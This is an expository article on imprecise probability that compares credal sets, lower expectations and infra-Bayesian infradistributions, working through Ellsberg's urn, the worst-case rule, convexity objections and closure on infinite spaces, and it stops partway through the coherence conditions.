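# Three definitions of an imprecise probability distribution and how they relate in infra-Bayesianism

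## What an imprecise probability distribution is

An imprecise probability distribution describes uncertainty mathematically when no single probability distribution fits what someone knows. In ordinary probability theory, every event has one exact probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives an example where that precision seems excessive: the chance that global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone might answer 0.75 but be unable to say why it shouldn't be 0.7497. An imprecise distribution allows a weaker commitment, such as a range of probabilities.

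George Boole voiced this worry in 1854, and John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared. From the 1970s, the philosopher Isaac Levi represented a state of belief by a convex set of probability functions. The name "imprecise probability" caught on largely through Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*. Statisticians, economists and engineers now use such models. Infra-Bayesianism, a line of research in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), also uses them and adds a more general object.

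### One distribution and its expected payoffs

The precise case comes first, because everything later builds on it. A sample space X is the set of possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. A probability distribution p gives each outcome x a number p(x) that is at least 0, and these numbers add up to 1. A payoff function f also gives each outcome a number, the amount that some bet or action yields if x happens; the imprecise-probability literature calls f a gamble. The expected payoff of f under p weights each payoff by its probability:

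E_p(f) = Σ p(x) f(x), summed over all x in X.

Payoffs here are in units of value, and each additional unit is worth as much as the last, so the usual aversion to risking money doesn't apply. An agent with a single probability distribution chooses the option with the highest expected payoff. Bayesians call this distribution a prior when it describes the agent's beliefs before seeing the evidence.

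### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that this recipe cannot reproduce. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. Write t for the probability of black. Then P(red) = 1/3, P(black) = t and P(yellow) = 2/3 − t, where t can be anything from 0 to 2/3. (With real balls t moves in steps of 1/90. Treating it as continuous changes none of the worst cases below, since they all sit at the ends of the range.)

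Four bets each pay 1 if they win and 0 otherwise.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Expected payoff | Lowest value over all t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II: black | 0 | 1 | 0 | t | 0 |
| III: red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − t | 1/3 |
| IV: black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II, and bet IV to bet III. In both cases they prefer a risky bet, which has a known chance of winning, to an ambiguous one, whose chance of winning depends on the unknown t.

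No single prior produces both preferences. Preferring I to II requires t < 1/3, while preferring IV to III requires 2/3 > 1 − t, or t > 1/3. The contradiction remains even if the probability of red is not fixed at 1/3. If the three colours have probabilities r, b and y, the two preferences require r > b and b + y > r + y, and the second inequality simplifies to b > r.

Putting probabilities on t itself does not remove the contradiction, because any weighting of the possible values still averages to a single number. For example, if every value from 0 to 2/3 is equally likely, the average of t is 1/3, so bets I and II tie at 1/3 and bets III and IV tie at 2/3.

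The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this pattern of choice robust among many experimental subjects but far from universal, and cites experiments from 2012 and 2016 that suggest it is rarer than people had thought. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein propose a rival explanation. Outside the laboratory, a stranger who offers a bet usually has some advantage, so people may behave as if the other side could manipulate the odds. A game with precise probabilities can model that suspicion and yield the same choices. The urn example still proves that one prior cannot express every coherent-looking pattern of choice, which is all the definitions need, but it does not prove that people carry sets of distributions in their heads.

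### Knightian uncertainty and the worst-case rule

The bettor's ignorance of t is an example of Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which probability distribution is right, with no probabilities over the candidates. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. A bettor who believes with low confidence that t = 1/3 still has a prior, so their uncertainty is not Knightian. The same is true of a bettor who has a precise belief but cannot introspect well enough to report it. The philosopher Katie Steele used the urn to make this point. The bettor in the urn example cannot have an unreported precise belief within the range, because no value of t would rationalise their choices.

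Without a prior, the agent needs another way to choose. The worst-case rule values each option by its lowest expected payoff over the distributions allowed, and then picks the option with the highest such value. If C is the set of allowed distributions and f_a is the payoff function of option a, the agent picks the a that maximises

min E_p(f_a), with the minimum over all p in C.

The last column of the table gives each bet's value under the rule. Bet I beats bet II by 1/3 to 0, and bet IV beats bet III by 2/3 to 1/3, which is the usual pattern. The rule avoids the contradiction because the worst distribution depends on the bet. The worst t is 0 for a bet on black and 2/3 for a bet on red or yellow. An agent with one prior has to use the same t for both bets.

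The set can be narrower than total ignorance would make it. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a master's thesis, analyses Ellsberg's two-urn version of the problem. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture, and each bet pays $100 for naming the right colour. People usually value bets on red and black equally within each urn, but value bets on the unknown urn less. Under any single prior, the two bets on the unknown urn are worth $100 together, so they cannot both be worth less than $50. If the probability of red can instead lie anywhere between 1/2 − s and 1/2 + s, each bet is worth 100(1/2 − s) dollars under the worst-case rule, or $30 if s = 0.2. If s = 0, the set contains only one distribution, and each bet is worth its ordinary expected value of $50.

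With a set of distributions, randomising between options can beat the best of them under this rule, as Kosoy notes, which is impossible with a single prior. In the 90-ball urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a worst-case value of 0. If a fair coin decides which bet to take, the expected payoff is t/2 + (2/3 − t)/2 = 1/3 for every t, so the worst case is also 1/3. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed that an agent follows this rule, for some closed convex set of priors, if its preferences satisfy the standard axioms with two changes. The independence axiom applies only to mixtures with a constant payoff, and an added axiom expresses the preference for hedging by requiring that mixing two equally good options never makes things worse.

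The worst-case rule is mathematically equivalent to a two-player game in which an opponent picks the distribution after seeing the agent's choice. Infra-Bayesian writers call this opponent Murphy. Using the rule doesn't require believing that Murphy exists, because the minimum is a guarantee, and an agent that faces no adversary can expect to do at least as well. There are other ways to decide with a set of distributions, and *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares several, but lower expectations and infra-Bayesianism are both based on worst-case valuation.

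### Infra-Bayesianism and the missing hypothesis

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of agents that learn about an unknown environment while acting in it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes under the name Diffractor, introduced it in a series of posts in August 2020. The opening post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, credits Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel with writing everything up and filling out the proofs. Kosoy was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, when the podcast AXRP (2021) interviewed her in March of that year.

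Imprecise probability distributions address non-realizability, the problem that the true environment may not match any hypothesis the agent can hold. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over hypotheses, and the theorems that guarantee good predictions assume that this prior gives the truth a nonzero probability. This assumption fails for an agent in the real world, because the world contains the agent and things more complex than it, and no agent can compute an exact model of something more complex than itself.

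The failure can be mild or serious. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the first post in Brittany Gelb's introduction to the subject, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, illustrates both cases with a learner who assumes that a coin has a fixed unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. After h heads in n flips, this learner gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips in fact alternate strictly between heads and tails, the prediction settles near 1/2, which is wrong but tolerable. The error is worse if the flips come in blocks that double in length, with one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven flips the learner has seen five heads and gives heads a probability of 6/9, but the next eight flips are all tails. The same thing happens at the end of every block, however much data the learner has seen.

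A hypothesis that is a set of distributions can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. Diffractor and Vanessa give the example of a sequence in which every other bit is 0. The matching hypothesis is the set of all distributions that satisfy this constraint. An agent can learn and exploit this pattern even if it could never compute the process that generates the other bits.

Gelb's post also includes an example where the failure loses money. Two independent yes-no questions are each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. Omega, an excellent predictor, picks one of them and offers a bet that pays $1.10 for a right answer and costs $1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his answer does not influence the truth, so he expects to gain 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05 and accepts. But Omega foresees his answers and asks a question he will get wrong if there is one,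 which happens three times in four. Bob therefore averages 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475 a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, makes no assumption about how Omega chooses. Her set contains a distribution under which any betting plan loses on average, while refusing is worth exactly zero, so she refuses. If Omega picked questions at random, she would be giving up an average of five cents a round.

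A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* questioned the argument from complexity, pointing out that a learner can sometimes identify a rule it cannot feasibly compute. For example, one rule might label a network of points by the size of its largest fully connected group, and another by the size of its largest group with no connections. Both are hard to compute in general, but a single query about a fully connected network tells them apart. Someone replying in the same discussion accepted the example but called such cases contrived. They thought it extremely implausible that people could, in practice, write down a class of hypotheses that an agent can feasibly learn and that includes an exact description of the universe. That seems right for agents acting in the open world, but an ordinary prior can still work perfectly well for narrow, well-understood tasks.

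### The three definitions

The urn and the missing hypothesis both call for something wider than one distribution. There are three ways to define it:

1. A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions on the sample space, namely those that the belief allows.
2. A lower expectation is a function that takes any payoff function and returns its worst-case expected payoff.
3. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, each of which is a probability distribution multiplied by a scale λ together with a guaranteed payoff b.

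For the urn, the credal set contains one distribution for each t between 0 and 2/3. The lower expectation assigns 1/3 to the bet on red and 0 to the bet on black, and it also assigns a number to every other payoff function on the three colours.

Credal sets and lower expectations are equivalent, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience. Minimising the expected value of a payoff function f over a credal set gives the lower expectation of f. Conversely, the credal set consists of exactly those distributions whose expected value of f is at least the lower expectation for every f, as *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) sets out for finite sample spaces.

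Infradistributions generalise credal sets, which generalise probability distributions, as nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* states. An a-measure with λ = 1/2 and b = 1/4 values the bet on red at 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 = 5/12 and a bet that never pays anything at 1/4, which no probability distribution can do. Kosoy and Appel added the two extra numbers so that an agent which updates on evidence can keep track of what it stood to gain had events gone otherwise. A credal set corresponds to a crisp infradistribution, in which the a-measures that matter all have λ = 1 and b = 0. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives the offset b as the reason for not treating the theory as a mere application of credal sets.

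Authors do not share a list of three definitions, and their terminology varies. Many use "imprecise probability distribution" to mean only the credal set. *Imprecise Probability I* does this, and notes that Kosoy's infradistributions go beyond credal sets. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* uses "imprecise distribution" for any nonempty set of distributions and "credal set" only for the closed convex ones. According to *Geometrical and topological properties of credal set operator*, the set corresponding to a lower expectation is also called its "core" or "structure". Teaching slides from SIPTA (2026), the field's learned society, list many more representations of uncertainty, including possibility distributions, sets of desirable gambles and choice functions.

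The three degrees in Teddy Seidenfeld's *Three degrees of Imprecise Probability [IP] Theory* (2015) are stages of theory, not the three definitions compared here. The first stage covers prices for single gambles, the second covers comparisons between pairs of options, and the third covers choice functions, which record what an agent would accept from a whole menu. Infra-Bayesian writing uses classes that lie between credal sets and the most general infradistributions. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* needs only credal sets until its fifth part, which introduces objects called contributions and supracontributions to handle problems in which the environment predicts the agent's policy.

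## Writing a belief as a closed convex set of distributions

Writing a belief as a credal set takes four steps:

1. Fix the sample space X.
2. Write each thing the agent knows as a constraint on the distribution P.
3. Take every distribution on X that satisfies all the constraints.
4. Take the convex hull of this set and close it, which adds whatever distributions the set still needs to be convex and closed.

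In the 90-ball urn, X consists of the colours red, black and yellow. The distributions on X, written as triples of probabilities, form a triangle with one colour certain at each corner. The triples that satisfy the bettor's only constraint, P(red) = 1/3, form a line segment across the triangle, parallel to the side between the black and yellow corners. The segment runs from (1/3, 0, 2/3), where no balls are black, to (1/3, 2/3, 0), where none are yellow. It is already closed and convex, so step 4 adds nothing. If the bettor also wrote down that balls come in whole numbers, step 3 would give only 61 points along the segment, and step 4 would fill the gaps between them.

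### Mixtures, convex sets and closed sets

A mixture of two distributions p and q is αp + (1 − α)q, for some α between 0 and 1. You can sample from it by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability α, then drawing from p on heads and from q on tails. A set of distributions is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it, and consists of all mixtures of finitely many members of the original set. A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members.

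Brittany Gelb's introduction to infra-Bayesianism illustrates these conditions with two outcomes, 0 and 1. The number a = P(0) determines the distribution, so a set of distributions can be written as a set of numbers between 0 and 1.

- The interval 0 ≤ a ≤ 1/4 is closed and convex, so it is a credal set. It fits an urn of 100 red and black balls when the observer has learned only that at most 25 are red, with 0 standing for red.
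- The interval 0 < a < 1 is convex but not closed. It contains a = 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and so on, but not their limit, 0. A bet that pays 1 on outcome 0 has no lowest expected payoff over this set, because the values get as close to 0 as one likes without reaching it.
- The union of 0 ≤ a ≤ 1/4 and 3/4 ≤ a ≤ 1 is closed but not convex. Mixing a = 1/4 and a = 3/4 in equal parts gives a = 1/2, which lies in neither interval.

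The convex hull of the union is the whole range from 0 to 1, which is also the credal set of someone who knows nothing about the urn. Step 4 seems to lose knowledge about the urn, and most of the argument about convexity is over whether this loss matters.

### Which constraints need the fourth step

Many constraints already define a closed convex set of distributions. A bound on an expected payoff, E_P(f) ≥ c, does so because it is a linear inequality in the probabilities. Any number of such constraints together also define a closed convex set. Bounds on the probability of an event have this form, and so do comparisons such as "black is at least as likely as yellow". A bound on a conditional probability can be rewritten in this form. For example, "given clouds, rain is at least 70% likely" becomes P(rain and clouds) − 0.7 P(clouds) ≥ 0.

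Miranda (2025), in *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions*, describes some standard kinds of credal set, including one defined by a lowest and a highest probability for each outcome. At least one distribution satisfies these bounds if and only if the lower bounds add up to no more than 1 and the upper bounds to no less than 1. If someone claims that each of two exclusive outcomes has a probability of at least 0.6, the claims contradict each other, so the set is empty.

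Another kind, the contamination model, starts from a best guess p₀ and contains every distribution (1 − δ)p₀ + δq, where q is any distribution. For example, δ might be the share of the data that is corrupt. For a die that is probably fair, with δ = 0.1, each face has a probability between 0.15 and 0.25. The worst-case value of a payoff function is then 0.9 times its average over the six faces plus 0.1 times its lowest payoff.

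A credal set defined by finitely many linear constraints on a finite sample space is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. The expected payoff is linear in the distribution, so it always reaches its lowest value at a corner. The urn's credal set has two corners, so finding a bet's worst-case value takes two calculations. If a bet pays 2 on red, 5 on black and −1 on yellow, its expected payoff is 0 at the corner with no black balls and 4 at the corner with no yellow ones, so its worst-case value is 0.

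Strict inequalities, either-or statements and independence do not always give closed convex sets. A strict inequality such as P(black) > 1/3 can leave out the boundary, and closing the set restores it. An either-or statement gives a union of sets, which is usually not convex, and independence usually gives a curved, non-convex set. People's use of the term "credal set" reflects this difficulty. Miranda notes that they usually, but not always, take credal sets to be convex, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term for any set of probability functions.

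### Why the hull leaves worst-case values unchanged

Step 4 is harmless for an agent that follows the worst-case rule. Let S be any nonempty set of distributions on a finite sample space, and let C be its closed convex hull. Let f be a payoff function, and let v be the greatest lower bound of E_p(f) over all p in S.

- Suppose r is a mixture of members p₁, …, pₖ of S with weights α₁, …, αₖ. Then E_r(f) = α₁E_{p₁}(f) + … + αₖE_{pₖ}(f). This is an average of numbers that are all at least v, so it is at least v.
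- Suppose r is the limit of a sequence of such mixtures. Their expected payoffs converge to E_r(f), and a limit of numbers that are at least v is also at least v.

So no distribution in C gives f an expected payoff below v. Since C contains S, the lowest expected payoff over C can't be above v either, so it equals v. The only difference is that C always contains a distribution that gives f an expected payoff of exactly v, while the distributions in S may only come close.

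The worst-case rule compares options only by these values, so it ranks them the same way for S and for C. This includes randomised options, since tossing a coin between two bets amounts to taking a third bet that pays their average. Kosoy concludes that a set and its closed convex hull are "equivalent for all practical purposes", so a theory might as well use only closed convex sets. The hull is also the largest set with the same worst-case values, which is why each lower expectation corresponds to exactly one credal set.

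This equivalence holds only once every constraint is in place. Suppose an agent knows that a is either at most 1/4 or at least 3/4, and immediately takes the hull, which is the full range from 0 to 1. The agent then learns that a is at most 1/2. Applying this constraint to the hull leaves 0 ≤ a ≤ 1/2, so a bet on outcome 1 has a worst-case value of 1/2. Applying it to the original union leaves 0 ≤ a ≤ 1/4, so the same bet has a worst-case value of 3/4. Keeping the original set and taking the hull after all constraints have been added avoids this discrepancy.

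### Levi's E-admissibility

The proof depends on the decision rule. Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, allows an option if it has the highest expected payoff under at least one distribution in the set. The rule may allow several options, and it does not rank them. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule is the same as maximising expected payoff.

Consider three options on the two-outcome space, where a is again the probability of outcome 0.

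| Option | Pays on 0 | Pays on 1 | Expected payoff | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | a | a ≥ 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 − a | a ≤ 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 ≤ a ≤ 0.6 |

Suppose the agent knows that a is either at most 1/4 or at least 3/4. Under every distribution in this set, either A or B has an expected payoff of at least 0.75, so option C is never best and is not E-admissible. But the convex hull also contains a = 1/2, where A and B are worth 0.5 each and C is worth 0.6. All three options are E-admissible relative to the hull.

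*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (Kyburg and Pittarelli, 2013) gives a case with three outcomes and two distributions. One action has an expected utility of 3.5625 under the first distribution, where a second action has 4.375, and 2.9375 under the second distribution, where a third action has 3.125. The first action is not the best under either distribution, but it is the best under their equal mixture. Enlarging a set of distributions can only add E-admissible options, so the drawback of taking the convex hull is what Kyburg and Pittarelli call unnecessary indecisiveness.

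An agent that follows the worst-case rule would choose C in the example above, whichever set it uses, because A and B each have a worst case of 0, a coin toss between them is worth 0.5, and C guarantees 0.6. But E-admissibility rules out C on the original set. Neither result seems mistaken, because the rules have different aims. E-admissibility keeps every option that is best under some distribution in the set, while the worst-case rule selects the option with the highest guaranteed value.

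E-admissibility distinguishes this set from its convex hull only when the agent has three or more options. If the agent chooses between only A and C, E-admissibility allows C, because C is better whenever a is at most 1/4. It also allows C when the only alternative is B, because C is better whenever a is at least 3/4. When all three options are available, C is E-admissible under the hull but not under the original set.

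Miranda lists three rules besides E-admissibility, and taking the convex hull of the set doesn't change which options they allow. One is the worst-case rule. Under maximality, an option is ruled out only if a single alternative has a higher expected payoff under every distribution. Under interval dominance, it is ruled out only if its highest expected payoff is below another option's lowest. Both depend on whether an expected payoff, or the difference between two, stays on one side of a threshold for every distribution in the set. If it does, it also stays there for every mixture of those distributions.

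### The objection from independence

Kyburg and Pittarelli's main objection to convexity concerns independence. Two events are independent if the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose someone has two coins from the same mint and knows that either each coin has a 0.1 probability of landing heads or each has a 0.9 probability. The tosses are independent in either case.

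| Result | Both 0.1 | Both 0.9 | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Heads, tails | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Tails, heads | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Tails, tails | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

Under the mixture, each coin lands heads with probability 0.5, and both land heads with probability 0.41. If the coins were independent, both would land heads with probability 0.25. Given that one coin lands heads, the other does too with probability 0.41/0.5 = 0.82.

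This happens with nearly every pair of distributions. If events A and B are independent under both p and q, then mixing p and q with weights α and 1 − α produces a gap between P(A and B) and P(A)P(B) of

α(1 − α) × (p(A) − q(A)) × (p(B) − q(B)).

The gap is zero only if one of the weights is zero or if p and q agree about A or about B. In the coin example it is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem for groups. If every member of a committee thinks that two events are independent, it seems that the group should too, but averaging the members' probabilities does not preserve independence.

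Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning*, distinguishes convexity of a set of distributions from convexity in a parameter. If a coin's bias is its probability of heads, the biases from 0.1 to 0.5 form a convex set of numbers, but the corresponding distributions over two independent tosses form a curve, which is not convex. An equal mixture of the distributions at the two ends of the curve gives two heads a probability of 0.13, while a coin with the average bias of 0.3 gives two heads a probability of 0.09.

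Kyburg and Pittarelli turn this gap into a betting argument. An agent believes that a coin's tosses are independent and that its probability of heads, p, lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The agent uses the equal mixture of the two ends to set prices, so two heads has probability 0.13 and heads followed by tails has probability 0.17. An opponent sells the agent a ticket for $13 that pays $100 on two heads, and buys from the agent for $25.50 a ticket that pays $150 on heads followed by tails. Both prices are fair by the agent's own numbers. The opponent's expected gain is

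−250p² + 150p − 12.50 dollars.

The agent's expected loss is zero at p = 0.1 and p = 0.5 and positive everywhere between, peaking at $10 at p = 0.3. The agent cannot expect to gain from these bets under any bias it considers possible, and it will usually lose.

Kyburg and Pittarelli are too broad in concluding that posting odds from the hull, but outside the original set, leads to long-run loss. The trap works because this mixture puts all its weight on the two ends of the range. If the agent instead spreads weight over every bias from 0.1 to 0.5 and sets prices from the result, the opponent's expected gain, averaged with those weights, is zero. It therefore can't be positive at some biases without being negative at others. Likewise, for the coins from the mint, any bet that is fair under the equal mixture and gives the opponent an expected gain at 0.1 must give an equal expected loss at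 0.9.

### Levi's defence and the infra-Bayesian answer

The seriousness of the objection depends on what the members of the set represent. In Kyburg and Pittarelli's example, a manufacturer has made a die so that either the 1 is more likely than normal by 1/12 and the 2 less likely by the same amount, or the reverse. The convex hull of these two distributions includes the fair die's distribution, but the manufacturer did not make a fair die. If the members are hypotheses about the physical die, the hull therefore contains one known to be false.

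In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985), Levi instead treats the members of the set as probability functions that a rational agent may use to assess expected utility, and holds that agents often should not settle on exactly one. The agent is then in conflict between several functions, and a mixture is a compromise between them. *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* describes the convex hull as the set of permissible resolutions of this conflict.

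On this reading, someone who gives equal credence to the two kinds of coin from the mint should not treat the tosses as independent, because the first toss is evidence about which kind they have. For that person, the 0.82 in the coin example is the right prediction. The mixture describes an opinion about the coins, and each coin still has a bias of either 0.1 or 0.9. But this defence does not solve the problem shown by options A, B and C. An agent who is sure that a is not near 1/2, and who refuses to weigh the two possibilities against each other, may reasonably object to a rule that permits C on the basis of a mixture the agent rejects.

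Gelb's argument for convexity has a similar limit. She argues that an observer who considers several distributions possible, and has no view about which are more likely, should also consider their mixtures possible. This holds if the mixtures represent opinions, but not if they represent physical hypotheses, as the die example shows.

Infra-Bayesianism does not need to settle whether the added mixtures are really possible, because its agents use only worst-case values and taking the hull leaves these unchanged. In the betting argument, an agent that follows the worst-case rule evaluates the two tickets together. Buying both has an expected loss of $10 at p = 0.3, while refusing is worth zero, so the agent refuses whether it uses the original curve of distributions or its hull.

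The hull also keeps more of the original knowledge than the independence objection suggests, if the sample space covers both tosses. A bet that the two coins from the mint will match wins with probability 0.82 under both original distributions, and therefore under every mixture of them. This information is lost only if someone takes the hull for a single toss, which gives every bias from 0.1 to 0.9, and then treats each of these as a possible bias shared by both coins. That set includes a pair of fair coins, so the bet's worst-case value falls to 0.5. Step 1 of the procedure therefore affects the answer, because the sample space needs to include everything that a later bet might depend on.

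Events can still be independent at the corners of a convex set. In the coin example, the hull is a line segment, and the tosses are independent at both ends. Researchers call this strong independence, meaning that the credal set is the hull of distributions that each make the events independent. Fabio Cozman's *Sets of probability distributions, independence, and convexity* (2012) starts from Kyburg and Pittarelli's discussion, reviews the competing concepts of independence for sets, and justifies the strong version using exchangeability, the assumption that the order of observations makes no difference.

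Kyburg and Pittarelli would drop convexity and keep the original set. They point out that this set is a subset of its convex hull and so more informative, and they suggest that it may be as easy to compute with. Keeping it seems better for an agent that uses E-admissibility whenever the agent's knowledge includes an either-or statement or an independence assumption. If the agent uses the worst-case rule instead, the extra information would never affect a decision once all the constraints have been applied.

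### Closure on infinite sample spaces

On a finite sample space, the same sequences of distributions converge under all the usual distances, so "closed" has one meaning. On an infinite space, a sequence can converge under one distance but not another, so the definition of a credal set has to specify which kind of convergence it uses.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Take X to be the numbers from 0 to 1, and consider the point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, each of which puts all its probability on one number. Each is at distance 1 from the point mass at 1, because it gives the event "the outcome is exactly 1" probability 0, while the point mass at 1 gives it probability 1. The point masses therefore get no closer to the point mass at 1 in total variation, even though the numbers they sit on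 approach 1.

In the weak topology, by contrast, a sequence of distributions pₙ converges to p if E_{pₙ}(f) converges to E_p(f) for every bounded continuous payoff function f. The expected payoff under a point mass at x is f(x), and the values f(0.9), f(0.99), f(0.999) and so on converge to f(1) because f is continuous. So the point masses at these points converge weakly to the point mass at 1.

Kosoy and Appel chose the weak topology for infra-Bayesianism. One benefit is that it avoids having two different sets express what is, for a worst-case agent, a single belief. This can happen when sets are closed in total variation. The convex hull of the point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, closed in total variation, does not include the point mass at 1. Adding that point mass and its mixtures with the rest gives a different convex set that is also closed in total variation, but both sets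 give every continuous payoff function the same worst-case value. For the payoff 1 − x, for example, the greatest lower bound is 0 in both. Closing the first set in the weak topology adds the point mass at 1, which is the limit of the others, so the two sets become one.

The proof that closing a set is harmless covers only continuous payoffs. A bet that pays 1 if the outcome is below 1, and 0 if it is exactly 1, is certain to pay 1 under each of the original point masses. Weak closure adds the point mass at 1, under which the bet pays nothing, so its worst-case value falls from 1 to 0. The proof requires expected payoffs to converge when the distributions do, which may fail for a discontinuous payoff.

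Weak convergence also suits an agent that learns over time. Let X be the set of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, and compare a source that produces only 0s with one that produces n 0s and then only 1s. The total variation distance between them is 1 for every n, because they always produce different sequences. In the weak topology, the second source converges to the first as n grows. Suppose the agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step, depending on the sequence so far, and discounts each step by a factor of 0.9, with total payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then its total payoffs under the two sources differ by at most 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.005 for n = 50. A hypothesis that is accurate for a very long time is therefore almost as good for this agent as a perfect one, even if the total variation distance between them is 1.

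The remaining condition is compactness, which means that every sequence in the set has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. A continuous function on a compact set reaches its minimum, so for every continuous payoff function, some distribution in the set gives the lowest expected payoff. If X is a compact metric space, such as a closed interval or the space of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, the set of all distributions on X is compact in the weak topology, and so is every closed subset of it.

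On other spaces, a closed convex set may contain no distribution that achieves the worst case. Let X be the positive whole numbers and take the set of all distributions on X, which is closed and convex. The payoff 1/n has expected value 1/n under the point mass at n, so its expected value can be made arbitrarily close to zero, but no distribution makes it exactly zero. To rule this out, the definition of a credal set on such a space has to require compactness separately.

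## Writing a belief as a lower expectation

A lower expectation gives every payoff function f one number, its worst-case expected payoff over a credal set C:

h(f) = min E_P(f), with the minimum over all P in C.

Because h takes a whole function as input and returns a number, mathematicians call it a functional. In the 90-ball urn, the expected payoff of f is f(red)/3 + t·f(black) + (2/3 − t)·f(yellow). It is lowest when the uncertain 2/3 all goes to whichever of black and yellow pays less, so

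h(f) = f(red)/3 + (2/3)·min(f(black), f(yellow)).

The formula agrees with the worst-case values found earlier, and it covers every other bet on the urn too.

Two extreme beliefs have simpler formulas. An agent with a single distribution p has h(f) = E_p(f). An agent that knows only which outcomes are possible has h(f) = min f, the lowest payoff among those outcomes. The urn's formula is a weighted average of these two kinds, with weight 1/3 on certainty that the ball is red and 2/3 on knowing only that it is black or yellow.

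Quaeghebeur (2026), in *Imprecise probability foundations*, sets up a medical problem with the same structure. A cheap blood test on eight people finds one with group AB, two with group O and five who have either A or B, which the test cannot tell apart. If a doctor uses these frequencies as probabilities, then

h(f) = (5/8)·min(f(A), f(B)) + f(AB)/8 + f(O)/4.

The doctor can choose between two treatments whose effectiveness depends on the blood group.

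| Option | A | B | AB | O | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.425 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.425 |
| Coin toss between them | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.456 |

Treatment 1 does worst if all five people have group A, and treatment 2 does worst if they all have group B. The coin toss is equally effective for both groups, so the missing information doesn't matter. The lower expectation of the coin toss is higher than that of either treatment.

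### Buying and selling prices

Peter Walley called h(f) the lower prevision of f and interpreted it as the upper limit of the prices worth paying for f. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* says that the agent will buy f for any price below h(f), and that the theory leaves open whether the agent will buy f when the price is exactly h(f).

Selling f for a price c has the same effect as buying −f for −c. The lowest price at which the agent will sell f is therefore −h(−f), the upper expectation of f, which is also the highest expected payoff of f over the credal set. For the urn it is

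−h(−f) = f(red)/3 + (2/3)·max(f(black), f(yellow)).

The bettor would buy a bet on red for anything below 1/3 and sell it for anything above 1/3. For a bet on black, the highest buying price is 0 and the lowest selling price is 2/3. These differ because the bettor doesn't know t.

In Bruno de Finetti's older theory, the two prices are always equal, because he assumed that someone unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be willing to sell it at that price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Walley built his theory on that insight.

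The worst-case rule gives the same buying and selling prices as Walley's theory. Buying f for c leaves the agent with f − c, whose worst-case value is h(f) − c, and refusing is worth 0. An agent that follows the rule therefore buys below h(f), sells above −h(−f), and does neither in the gap between them. Walley's theory is less strict about the gap. Wheeler stresses in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* that an agent is not obliged to trade or to abstain there.

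The two approaches can also lead to different choices between bets, even with the same functional h, because their decision rules differ. Under the worst-case rule, an agent prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, because the lower expectations are 1/3 and 0. *Imprecision (not as a problem, but as part of the solution)* (de Cooman, 2022) sets out a rule under which an agent prefers f to g if the exchange f − g has a positive lower expectation, or if the agent can only gain from it. Swapping a bet on black for a bet on red pays 1 on red, −1 on black and 0 on yellow, so its lower expectation is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. The reverse swap also has a lower expectation of −1/3, so this agent has no preference between red and black.

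### The conditions for coherence

Not every functional is the lower expectation of some credal set. A functional h is a coherent lower expectation if it satisfies three conditions for all payoff functions f and g:

- Bound: h(f) ≥ min f.
- Superadditivity: h(f + g) ≥ h(f) + h(g).
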